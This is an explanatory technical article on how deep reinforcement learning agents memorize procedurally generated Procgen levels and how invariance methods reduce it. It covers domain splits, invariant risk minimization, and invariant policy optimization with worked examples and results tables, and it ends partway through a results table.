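# Invariance regularizers across procedurally generated training levels in deep reinforcement learning

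## How agents memorize procedurally generated levels

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning the agent is a neural network, and its observation is often an image from a video game. The network can score very well on the levels it trained on but badly on new levels of the same game, because it has partly memorized the training levels. Invariance regularizers are changes to the training procedure that counteract this. They push the network to base its actions on features that mean the same thing across all of its training data, and to ignore features that only distinguish one part of the data from another.

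### Levels from seeds

To study the problem, researchers need games with a very large number of levels. A procedural generator can supply them because it builds each level from random choices. These choices come from a pseudorandom number routine, which starts from an integer called the seed. The routine's output looks random but is completely determined by the seed, so the same seed always gives the same level.

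The standard collection of such games is Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. It has sixteen games, and researchers train a separate agent on each. In Maze, a mouse must find a piece of cheese. The generator picks a maze size between 3×3 and 25×25 and lays out the corridors with Kruskal's algorithm. In CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the far right, the generator picks the number and type of platform sections, the position of the crates, and the obstacles. In all sixteen games, it also picks the artwork and the background.

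In every game, the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from the same fifteen actions, some of which do nothing in some games. The games are deterministic, so a sequence of moves that solved a level once will solve it again.

Procgen has two difficulty settings. In hard mode, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels and train for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 GPU hours per game. Easy mode takes about three hours, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps, and *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes using the first 200 levels as common practice. According to the documentation of the software toolkit DI-engine, the lowest seed and the number of levels determine the training set. For instance, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) used seeds 1 to 200 in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

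After training, the researchers test the agent on the full distribution of levels, generated from arbitrary seeds, with no further learning. A test level could coincide with a training level, but this hardly ever happens. The original release of CoinRun had 2³² seeds, so a random draw would hit one of 200 training levels about once in 21 million tries. During training, however, the agent sees the same levels repeatedly. Twenty-five million steps over 200 levels is an average of 125,000 steps per level, which gives the agent ample opportunity to memorize them.

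### The agent and its training objective

The usual agent has an encoder, a convolutional network that turns the image into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The policy, or actor, uses this vector to compute a probability for each of the fifteen actions. The value function, or critic, uses it to predict future reward, discounted so that later rewards count for less. With Procgen's usual discount factor of 0.999 per step, a coin 100 steps away counts for about 90 percent of its full value.

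The critic is there to help train the actor. A reward at the end of a level says little about which of the preceding moves deserved it. The algorithm therefore estimates an advantage for every move: how much better that action was than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. It does so by comparing successive predictions. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $V(s_t)$ the predicted value of the observation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, then

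$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

measures how far the step turned out better or worse than the critic had predicted. The advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ is a sum of $\delta_t$ and the later differences, with weights that shrink at every step.

The standard baseline on Procgen is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between playing and learning. In the Procgen setup for easy mode, 64 copies of the game run in parallel for 256 steps each, and the algorithm then makes three passes over the resulting 16,384 steps before it discards them and plays on. In each pass it tries to increase

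$$J = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big) - c_1\big(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi](s_t)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the collected steps and $\rho_t$ is the probability of the chosen action under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data.

The first term makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, within limits. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$, the usual setting, and the old policy jumped with probability 0.10 in some situation. If the jump had a positive advantage, the term rises until the new probability reaches 0.12, then stays flat. If the jump had a negative advantage, the term rises until the probability falls to 0.08, then stays flat. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the full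 penalty in the sum. Clipping is meant to stop one batch of experience from changing the policy drastically, though *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it only removes the incentive for large changes and sets no hard limit on them.

The second term is the value loss, the squared error between the critic's predictions and a target computed from the rewards. The third is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over several actions, and so keeps the agent exploring. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight these two terms.

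Schulman and colleagues note that a network whose policy and value function share parameters needs an objective that combines the policy term and the value loss. Sharing the encoder is standard practice for agents that learn from images. Both terms then shape the same features, which can encode any cue that improves either term on the 200 training levels, even if the cue is irrelevant to playing the game.

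### A background that gives the level away

Suppose that only one of the 200 training mazes has a sandy background, and that in this maze the cheese lies up and to the left. The agent can reach the cheese by looking at the corridors and working out a route, or by recognizing the sand and repeating the moves that earned reward there before. Both methods collect the full reward every time, so the training signal does not favor the first. An agent that relies on the second has in effect learned a lookup table from backgrounds to routes. In a new maze with the same sandy background, it heads up and to the left and runs into a wall.

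An agent can also identify a training level by features other than its background. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) give an example in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid world in which the agent sees only the tiles next to it. A trail of pale green tiles leads to the goal in every level, but one training level also has a shortcut. An agent can recognize that level from its first view and take the shortcut. The learned route fails in a new level that has the same first view but no shortcut, while an agent that had learned to follow the green tiles would reach the goal.

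Trained networks do use cues like those in the two illustrations above. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports on an agent trained on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, with a reward for moving to the right. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner as well as clouds and background textures. When the researchers showed an agent only the scoreboard, it still reached the same training reward of 5,000. Those levels run the same way every time, so the agent could choose its next action from the timer alone.

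Raileanu and Fergus compared two levels of Ninja, a platform game in Procgen. One had a black background and the other a blue one. The opening scenes were alike in everything that matters for play, and the right move was the same in both. But a PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted more future reward for the black level, which was shorter. The background was relevant to the value but not to the choice of move, and one of the remedies starts from this asymmetry.

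Cobbe and colleagues tested an extreme case of memorization by training agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents always began on the same first level, moved on to the next only after solving it, and started over after any failure. In most games they became competent on the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### The generalization gap

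The usual measure of memorization is the generalization gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on unseen levels:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|L_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{i \in L_{\text{train}}} V_i^{\pi} \;-\; \frac{1}{|L_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{i \in L_{\text{test}}} V_i^{\pi}$$

Here $V_i^{\pi}$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect on level $i$, and $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ are the two sets of levels.

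Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO on 200 easy-mode levels of Maze. Over ten runs, the average return was 9.1 on the training mazes and 5.5 on unseen ones. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise, so it found the cheese in about nine out of ten training mazes but only a little more than half of the new ones.

Raw scores in Maze overstate how well PPO generalizes, because a policy can score points without seeing the maze. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked out to find the trivially achievable score, and for Maze in easy mode they set the bottom of their scale at 5. The maximum is 10. PPO covers 82 percent of that range on its 200 training levels but only 10 percent on new ones, so most of what it learned about mazes was specific to the ones it trained on.

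The gap between training and unseen levels is informative only alongside the return on unseen levels, because an agent that performs poorly on both can have a small gap. In Leaper, a game about crossing roads and rivers, PPO scored 5.5 out of 10 on training levels and 4.9 on unseen ones. The gap is narrow because the agent never became good at the training levels either. Garcin and colleagues mention the limiting case, in which destroying all information in the training data reduces the gap to exactly zero but leaves the agent useless.

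### More levels, less memorization

The most direct way to reduce memorization is to train on more levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on CoinRun with training sets of different sizes and averaged the results over five repetitions. The study predates Procgen and used an easier version of the game and 256 million training steps, so its scores (out of 100) are not directly comparable with later ones.

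| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |

The training score is nearly the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell that the agent in the first row fails on many new levels while the agent in the last row fails on almost none.

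The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a separate maze game, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, the same researchers found a gap of about 12 points with 16,000 levels, and it closed at around 128,000. On Procgen in hard mode, with training sets from 100 to 100,000 levels, PPO needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the post that announced the games, reports that agents begin to generalize at 500 to 1,000 levels. Once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score in many games, whereas in supervised learning training performance usually falls as examples are added. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which the agent can learn skills on the easier levels of a large set and use them on the harder ones.

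Easy mode has only 200 levels, well short of these numbers. This makes it a useful test for learning methods, because an agent has to learn a general skill from data it could also memorize. General-purpose regularizers help to some extent. On CoinRun with 500 levels, weight penalties, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), batch normalization and random masking of the image each improved the score on unseen levels. Combining weight penalties, batch normalization and masking did only slightly better than using any one of them, and the researchers suspected that the methods were all addressing much the same causes of poor generalization.

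Three other remedies target level-specific cues more directly. Invariant policy optimization looks for a policy, on a shared representation, that is optimal in every training domain at once. A domain is a group of training data, such as a level, a set of levels or a background. Methods with an adversarial penalty train a second network, the domain classifier, to identify an observation's domain from its features, and train the encoder to make that classifier less accurate. Decoupling gives the policy and the value function separate encoders, so that cues that only help predict reward no longer shape the features the policy uses.

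## What counts as a domain when training on many levels

Training on one undivided pool of levels gives an agent no way to identify spurious cues. An invariance penalty adds a comparison between domains. It can act only on differences between them, so its effect depends heavily on how researchers divide the levels into domains.

Papers differ in how they use "environment" and "domain". Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, use "environment" for one arrangement of obstacles, key, door and goal, and "domain" for a group of environments with a property in common. Their environment corresponds to a level in Procgen. In invariant risk minimization, the supervised learning method that inspired theirs, "environment" means what they call a domain.

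### How existing methods divide their data

Sonar and colleagues tested two kinds of domain with simulated robots. In a small grid world, the robot has to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. The key is red in one training domain, green in the other, and grey in the test. In the second task, a robot opens doors with a hook. The door hinges have no friction in one domain and a friction of 0.1 in the other, while the door's position, height and mass vary at random in both.

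Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021) used background images as domains in *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They took four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated movement problems, and placed the same robots in front of four still images during training and two new ones during testing. The domain classifier received the background's label along with the features.

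Roy and Konidaris (2020), in *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion*, modified all sixteen Procgen games so that the domains of each game differ only in how they look. Each trial had one source domain, in which the agent played for reward, and one target domain, which supplied images but no rewards. The target images came in random order and were not paired with source images of the same situation.

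The finest possible division makes every level its own domain. A discriminator that judges whether two observations come from the same level, or a classifier that predicts which level an observation comes from, would need the level's seed as its label. Garcin and colleagues trained such a classifier on 200 levels, but they used it to measure how much information about the level an agent's features contain and did not train the agent against it.

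Raileanu and Fergus used no domain labels. Their adversary takes the features of two observations from the same episode and predicts which came first.

| Domain | What varies | What stays fixed | Number of domains | Data in each | Who supplies the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key colour (invariant policy optimization) | Colour of the key | Movement, rewards, everything else in view | 2 in training, 1 in testing | 24 grid worlds | The researchers, who build the grid worlds |
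| Hinge friction (invariant policy optimization) | Friction of 0 or 0.1 | The task and the range of other door properties | 2 in training | 24 doors in one, 8 in the other | The researchers, who set the simulator |
| Background image (domain adversarial reinforcement learning) | The picture behind the robot | Movement and rewards | 4 in training, 2 in testing | All episodes with that background | The researchers, who choose the images |
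| Colour theme (Wasserstein domain confusion) | Appearance of the game | States, rules and rewards | 1 source and 1 target per trial | Full play in the source, only images from the target | The researchers, who modify the games |
| Single level (same-level discriminator or level classifier) | Layout, length and appearance together | The aim of the game | 200 in easy mode | About 125,000 steps, all in one layout | The generator, through the seed |
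| None (step-order adversary) | Position in the episode | The level | None | Pairs of observations from one episode | The record of play, through the order of the steps |

In the first four rows, a person decided which property the agent should ignore and arranged the data to match. Ordinary Procgen training provides the labels in the last two rows automatically, but nobody chose them to mark an irrelevant property. The step-order adversary never compares levels, since both of its observations come from the same episode. It is linked to level-specific cues indirectly, through the number of steps remaining, which the agent can often work out only by recognizing the level.

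Researchers can also create two domains from any collection of images. *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that creates a weakly altered and a strongly altered version of every observation, then trains the encoder so that a discriminator can't tell them apart. The alterations include shifts in position and changes in colour and texture. These domain labels also require no manual annotation. Both versions come from the same scene, so the best action is the same for both unless the strong alteration hides something the agent needs.

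### The condition on a useful split

Sonar and colleagues' method requires the training domains to correspond to different interventions that leave the optimal actions unaffected. In the causal theory they draw on, an intervention changes one or more parts of the process that produces the data and leaves the other parts working as before. For example, repainting the key is an intervention on what the robot sees, and oiling the hinge is an intervention on how the door moves.

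The condition can be written with the underlying state $s$, which records where the walls, the key and the robot are. Let $Q^*_d(s,a)$ be the highest return an agent can expect in domain $d$ after it takes action $a$ in state $s$. For any two domains $d$ and $d'$, and in every state $s$,

$$\arg\max_a Q^*_d(s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*_{d'}(s,a).$$

The best action must be the same in every domain, though the returns can differ. The domains must also differ in something that the agent might wrongly rely on, because identical domains would meet the first requirement but the agent would learn nothing from them.

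A control problem from the same paper fits both requirements well. The agent has to steer a system with a 20-number state, and it observes

$$o = \begin{bmatrix} W_c \\ W_d \end{bmatrix} s.$$

The matrix $W_c$ is the same in every domain and passes on the full state. The matrix $W_d$ is random and changes with the domain, and it adds between 100 and 2,000 extra numbers to the observation. Within one domain these numbers reliably track the state, so the agent can use them to choose actions. In the next domain they relate to the state differently, and a rule fitted to them gives the wrong action. The best action depends only on $s$, which the agent can always read from the first part of the observation. Sonar and colleagues trained with 2 to 10 such domains, and performance on a new domain improved as the number of training domains rose.

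Key colour meets the condition because any key in the grid world opens the door. If red keys opened only red doors, the robot would need the colour to know which key to fetch, and a penalty that removed it would do harm. Whether a property is safe to ignore depends on the rules of the game, so the researcher has to know those rules before choosing the domains. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) refer to a similar constraint on benchmark design as the "principle of unchanged optimality" in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When the reward differs between levels, the agent often needs some indication of the current goal, because otherwise no single policy can solve every level.

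Hinge friction fits the condition less well. A stiff hinge presumably needs a somewhat different force from a loose one, but the robot observes only the position and speed of its gripper and the position of the handle. Taken literally, the condition then fails for the exact forces. It comes closer to holding for the general manoeuvre, since a robot that hooks the handle properly can open both kinds of door. Pushing with the outside of the hook also works at low friction but becomes unreliable when the hinge is stiffer. Training frictions as close as 0 and 0.1 therefore provide little evidence against this worse technique.

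### Three ways to split the same 200 mazes

Suppose 40 of 200 training mazes have a sandy background, and the correct first move is up in 30 of those 40. In the other 160 mazes, up is correct half the time. The sand doesn't affect the route, so its association with moving up is an accident of the sample. Whether an invariance penalty can keep the agent from learning this association depends on how the researcher divides the mazes into domains.

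**Splitting by colour theme** puts the 40 sandy mazes in one domain and the other 160 in a second. A domain classifier can separate the two by background alone, so an encoder trained to make them indistinguishable to the classifier must drop the background from its features. This doesn't hurt the agent, because the route depends only on the corridors. The split needs a game with distinct themes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives Climber as a Procgen game whose background styles vary strongly between levels, whereas Roy and Konidaris describe the visual variation in Chaser as minimal.

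Sorting finished levels by theme can produce domains that also differ in layout. Up is the right first move in 75 percent of the sandy mazes but only 50 percent of the others, so the classifier can use the corridors as well as the theme to predict the domain. Training then encourages the encoder to discard some information about the corridors, which the agent needs. These chance differences shrink as the domains grow. Roy and Konidaris changed the games instead of sorting levels, so their two domains had the same states, rules and rewards.

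Requiring the policy to be optimal in both domains is less effective with this split. If a representation records only the background, the best response to sand in the first domain is to go up, and the second domain contains no sand for which another response would be better. A single action rule is therefore the best available in both domains, even though it ignores the corridors. The red and green keys have the same weakness in principle, because the definition permits a policy with separate routines for red and green keys.

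**Splitting the mazes at random into two halves** puts about 20 sandy mazes in each half, and up is the right first move in about 15 of those 20. Chance usually shifts that count by only one or two. Going up on sand therefore succeeds about equally often in both halves, and comparing them gives no reason to distrust sand as a cue. The halves would disagree if, say, one had 28 sandy mazes that all start with up and the other had 12, of which only 2 do. A random draw almost never produces such a split, and a researcher could arrange it on purpose only by already knowing about the sand.

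A domain classifier works no better. Sand is about equally common in both halves, so it doesn't reveal which half a maze is in, and the encoder can keep it without penalty. The classifier could still memorize which half each maze is in, but this would only weakly discourage the encoder from keeping features that identify individual mazes. Identifying one of 200 levels takes about 7.6 bits of information, and its half accounts for only one of them. An encoder could hide the half completely and still narrow every observation down to two mazes, one from each half.

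Rare cues barely help a classifier tell random halves apart. If only one of 200 mazes is sandy, the sand reveals which half that maze is in, but a classifier that uses this cue is right for 101 mazes, compared with 100 for one that always gives the same answer. Random halves fully satisfy the rule that the best actions stay unchanged, but they fail as domains because they are two samples from the same distribution, with no intervention between them.

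If each seed counts as a domain, there are 200 domains with one maze in each, and they differ in many ways at once. Raileanu and Fergus list differences in background, layout and dynamics, and in the positions, shapes and colours of objects. Levels also differ in length. The PPO agent needed 24 steps for the shorter of their two Ninja levels and 50 for the longer one.

A level classifier can use any of these differences. To make it fail completely, the encoder would have to remove the corridors as well as the sand, because the corridors identify a maze at least as well as its background does. But the mouse can't find the cheese without information about the corridors. A weak penalty might remove the sand and leave most of the corridors, but nothing in the seed indicates which of the two to drop. More play in the same level doesn't help, because the same corridors always appear with the same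 background.

With one domain per seed, the optimality requirement is instead too weak. An agent that has memorized a route through each of the 200 mazes is optimal in all 200 domains. Ordinary training already rewards this behavior, so the requirement adds nothing.

Another difficulty arises when the agent sees only part of a level. Two levels can look identical to the agent but have different best first moves, as in the grid world with the shortcut, so no rule based on that view alone can be optimal in both.

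### Seeds as opaque labels

The problem with using single seeds as domains is that a shared seed shows only that two observations come from the same level. Levels 17 and 18 are no more alike than levels 17 and 180, and a researcher has to generate the levels and look at them to find the sandy mazes or the long ones.

Kirk and colleagues classify benchmarks by how much control the researcher has over a level's context, their term for whatever determines the level. The context stays constant during an episode and can affect the starting state, the effects of actions, the rewards and the scene's appearance. In a controllable benchmark, the context consists of separate settings, such as a colour scheme or a friction coefficient, and the researcher can change one while holding the rest constant. In a purely procedural benchmark, the researcher chooses only a seed, and the generator sets everything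 else internally. Kirk and colleagues place Procgen in this second class. Of the 55 benchmarks in their survey, 21 use procedural generation, some alongside controllable settings.

They think that relying purely on procedural generation limits research. When researchers can choose only the seeds, the only meaningful difference between two experimental designs is the number of training levels. To test how well an agent handles one particular kind of change, researchers would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart to expose its separate settings. Setting those values deliberately often takes still more work.

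When an environment has named settings, a researcher can use them to verify that a test combines values in a new way. In one of the survey's examples, an agent trains in some simulations with gravity fixed at 1 and friction between 0.5 and 1, and in others with friction fixed at 1 and gravity between 0.5 and 1. A test with both values at 0.5 is a new combination, although the agent has met each value separately. Kirk and colleagues note that it is difficult to confirm that a Procgen test level contains a new combination.

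Their criticism is about testing, but it also applies to training invariant agents. The Procgen generator contains the factors that a good split would use, but the seed does not expose any of them. Roy and Konidaris had to modify the games to isolate appearance, and Sonar and colleagues chose tasks in which they could set the key colour or the friction directly.

Kirk and colleagues recommend keeping procedural generation, since it is often the only good way to obtain a large variety of states, but combining it with settings that the researcher controls. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game, the program generates the floor plans while the researcher can control the visual features. MiniHack, a family of grid-based games, lets the researcher specify a level in detail and leave any remaining parts to the generator. With such control, a researcher could show the same layout in several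 colour schemes and so vary the background independently of the corridors, which sorting seeds cannot guarantee.

Splitting the training levels into domains, however carefully, does not remove a cue that is present in all of them. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right, so running right and heading for the coin earn the same reward in every domain.

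## Policies that are optimal in every domain

After researchers divide the training data into domains, the learning algorithm needs a rule for using the differences between them. Invariant policy optimization uses a rule from supervised learning, where a network learns to predict known answers.

### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) starts with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographed cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a classifier trained on the pooled photographs can do well by using the ground. If cows stand on grass in 80 percent of the pictures from one country and 90 percent of those from another, the difference shows that the link between grass and cows is unstable, but pooling the pictures hides that difference.

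A numerical example from the same paper makes the problem exact. Let $X_1$ be a cause of the quantity $Y$, and let $X_2$ be a noisy reading of $Y$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both inputs gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. The weight is 0.91 in a domain where $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 0.95 in one where it is 20. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone gives $X_1$ a weight of 1 in both domains. A model trained on the pooled data relies mostly on $X_2$, so its predictions become useless in a new domain where $X_2$ is always one million. The rule that uses only $X_1$ works as well in the new domain as it did before.

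Invariant risk minimization searches for such a rule without being told which input is the cause. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a predictor $w$ turns the features into an answer. If $\ell^d$ is the average loss in domain $d$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{d} \ell^d(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w}\ \ell^d(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } d.$$

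The sum rewards accurate predictions, and the constraint admits only representations for which a single predictor is optimal in every domain at once. For squared error and cross-entropy, the two usual loss functions, this means that if the same features occur in two domains, the average answer that goes with them must be the same in both. The features may still be common in one domain and rare in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with methods that make the features equally distributed across domains. In the example above, $X_1$ varies more in one domain than in the other, so those methods would discourage the use of $X_1$, the only input worth keeping.

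The problem has two levels, because testing a single candidate $\Phi$ means finding the best predictor in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper version, IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself and $w$ is only a number that multiplies it:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_d \left[\ell^d(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell^d(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

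The derivative is zero in a domain if scaling all predictions there slightly up or down would not improve them. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this condition relative to accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that if a linear model is invariant across enough training domains, and those domains differ sufficiently, it is invariant across all the domains their theory allows. The number of training domains needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The researchers looked for a similar theorem for nonlinear models but did not find one.

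The main experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" used images of handwritten digits. Each label indicated whether the digit was below 5, but the researchers flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time. They then coloured each image red or green, so that the colour matched the label in 80 percent of the images in one training domain, 90 percent in the other and 10 percent in the test domain. A network trained on the pooled data reached 87.4 percent accuracy in training and 17.1 percent in the test. With the IRMv1 penalty, the figures were 70.8 and 66.9 percent. A network that saw only grey images reached 73.0 percent in the test.

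### One policy per domain

Sonar and colleagues put a policy in the place of the predictor and the return in the place of the loss. Let $R^d(\pi\circ\Phi)$ be the return that an agent can expect in domain $d$ when $\Phi$ turns its observations into features and $\pi$ chooses actions from them. Invariant policy optimization is the problem

$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi}\ \sum_{d} R^d(\pi\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi}\ R^d(\bar\pi\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } d.$$

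A policy that meets the constraint is an invariant policy. In the coloured-key task, $\Phi$ could drop the colour and keep the positions, and one action rule would then be the best available for both red and green keys.

To solve this problem, Sonar and colleagues adapted a method that Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) had developed for classifiers in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, rather than using the IRMv1 penalty. The method gives each domain its own predictor but always makes predictions with the average of them all. This is a game in the mathematical sense, in which each domain is a player that chooses its own predictor. The game is in equilibrium when no domain can lower its own loss by changing only its own predictor.

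Ahuja and colleagues proved that the averages reached at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors. For the main step, suppose there are $n$ domains and some $w'$ has a lower loss in domain 1 than the average does. Replacing domain 1's predictor with $n w'$ minus the sum of the other predictors makes the new average $w'$. This lowers the loss in domain 1, so the game was not in equilibrium. At equilibrium, the average must therefore be the best predictor for every domain. The argument needs a class of predictors in which sums and multiples of members are also members, so the size of the weights cannot be limited.

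In invariant policy optimization, each domain has its own policy network, and the agent always acts on the average of the networks' outputs. For discrete actions, each network scores every action, and the algorithm averages the scores and converts the averages into probabilities. If the network for red keys gives "forward" a score of 3 and the one for green keys gives it −1, the agent uses a score of 1. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a gripper, the algorithm averages the means and the standard deviations of the networks' normal distributions.

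Training proceeds by best responses, with the domains taking turns:

1. If $\Phi$ is trainable, the algorithm first improves it with a PPO update on the summed return of all domains.
2. The averaged policy plays in domain 1. PPO then changes only domain 1's network, in the direction that raises the averaged policy's return in domain 1.
3. The algorithm does the same for domain 2 and each later domain, leaving the other networks as they are.
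4. It recomputes the average and begins again.

Each domain can also have its own critic, which PPO updates together with the policy. No theorem guarantees that this procedure reaches an equilibrium, as Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge for their version.

In the two robot tasks, Sonar and colleagues skipped the first step and fixed $\Phi$ as the identity, which passes the observation on unchanged. They reasoned that a separate representation is unnecessary because the policy networks can learn to ignore the colour themselves. They also cite a theorem by Ahuja and colleagues that the game with an identity representation recovers all the invariant predictors (of bounded size) that other representations would allow. But the theorem covers only invertible representations, which cannot discard the colour. Whether the identity is good enough therefore depends on the task, as a small example shows.

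### When the colour weights cancel

Suppose a boat has to set its rudder to the angle $y = x + h$, where $x$ is its distance from the correct course and $h$ is the push of a current. Its sensors measure $x$ and the colour of a lamp, recorded as a number $k$, but not $h$. In domain 1, $k$ equals $h$ plus noise, and in domain 2, $-h$ plus noise. $x$, $h$ and the noise are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. The boat uses a linear rule that sets the rudder to $a x + c k$.

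The squared error in domain 1 is smallest with $a = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, because the lamp gives some information about the current there. In domain 2, the best weights are $a = 1$ and $c = -0.5$. The best $x$ weight is the same in both domains, so any pair of rules whose $x$ weights average 1 has the best $x$ weight for both, but the best colour weights have opposite signs.

Each domain's colour weight starts at zero and must stay between -3 and 3. The domains update their weights in turn, each bringing the average as close as possible to the value that is best for that domain.

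| Turn | Domain that moves | Colour weight of domain 1 | Colour weight of domain 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

After the fourth turn, both weights are at their limits, so neither domain can move the average any further in its own direction. The averaged rule is $y = x$, which ignores the lamp's colour. Pooled training would find the same rule if both domains supplied equal amounts of data. If three quarters of the data came from domain 1, pooled training would give the colour a weight of 0.25, but the game would still give it a weight of zero.

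The weights cancel only because of the limit. Without it, they keep growing and their average swings between 0.5 and −0.5 forever. In *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020) proved that the unlimited game has no equilibrium whenever the best weights differ between two domains. They also proved two results for the limited game, provided that the inputs whose best weights differ are uncorrelated with all the others. If the best weights have opposite signs, the average is zero. If they have the same sign, the average equals the one closer to zero. Suppose the lamp in domain 2 had the same sign as in domain 1 but noise of variance 4. The best colour weights would be 0.5 and 0.2, and the game would settle at 0.2. Pooling equal amounts of data would give about 0.29, so the game reduces the weight on colour but does not remove it.

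The limit made a large difference in one experiment in the same paper. The correct weights were 1 for a causal input and 0 for a spurious one. Pooled training and the game without a limit both gave 0.34 and 0.67, while the game with a limit of 2 gave 0.95 and 0.05. IRMv1 gave 0.63 and 0.44.

The boat example also shows the problem an identity representation can cause. If $\Phi$ keeps only $x$, the rule $y = x$ is the best available in both domains, so it is invariant. If $\Phi$ also keeps the lamp, each domain has a better rule that uses the lamp, and no single rule satisfies the constraint. The limited game still ends at $y = x$, but only because the two domains are deadlocked. This problem does not arise when the other inputs already determine the best action, as in the linear control task. A policy that ignores the distracting inputs is then optimal in every domain, even though $\Phi$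 passes them on.

Swings like those in the first turns of the table also occur in trained networks. On images of clothing with misleading colours, the averaged classifier of Ahuja and colleagues alternated between about 88 percent accuracy when it relied heavily on colour and 75 percent when it hardly used colour. They stopped training when the training accuracy was below a threshold, which they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This works if the researcher already knows that the less accurate state is the better one. Invariant policy optimization has no explicit limit on its weights and no such stopping rule. In the two robot tasks, it ran for a set number of steps, 120,000 for the keys and 25 million for the doors.

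### Linear control, coloured keys and doors

The linear control task includes distracting extra observations. The agent incurs a cost at every step, so lower numbers are better, and an oracle that reads the state directly has a cost of 32.1. Sonar and colleagues compared their method with gradient descent on the pooled domains, applied either to a single matrix or to a product of two. The product can't represent any additional policies, but earlier work had found that this overparameterization steers training towards policies that depend less on the distractors. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the cost in a new domain over ten random seeds.

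| Method | 2 domains, 1,000 distractors | 10 domains, 1,000 distractors | 5 domains, 100 distractors | 5 domains, 2,000 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 68.8 ± 3.9 | 46.3 ± 2.4 | 94.7 ± 8.2 |
| Overparameterization | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 51.4 ± 1.0 | 36.3 ± 0.5 | 79.1 ± 3.4 |
| Invariant policy optimization, identity | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 42.5 ± 2.0 | 59.4 ± 2.2 |
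| Invariant policy optimization, trained $\Phi$ | 71.3 ± 2.1 | 45.3 ± 0.45 | 38.5 ± 0.6 | 62.0 ± 1.6 |

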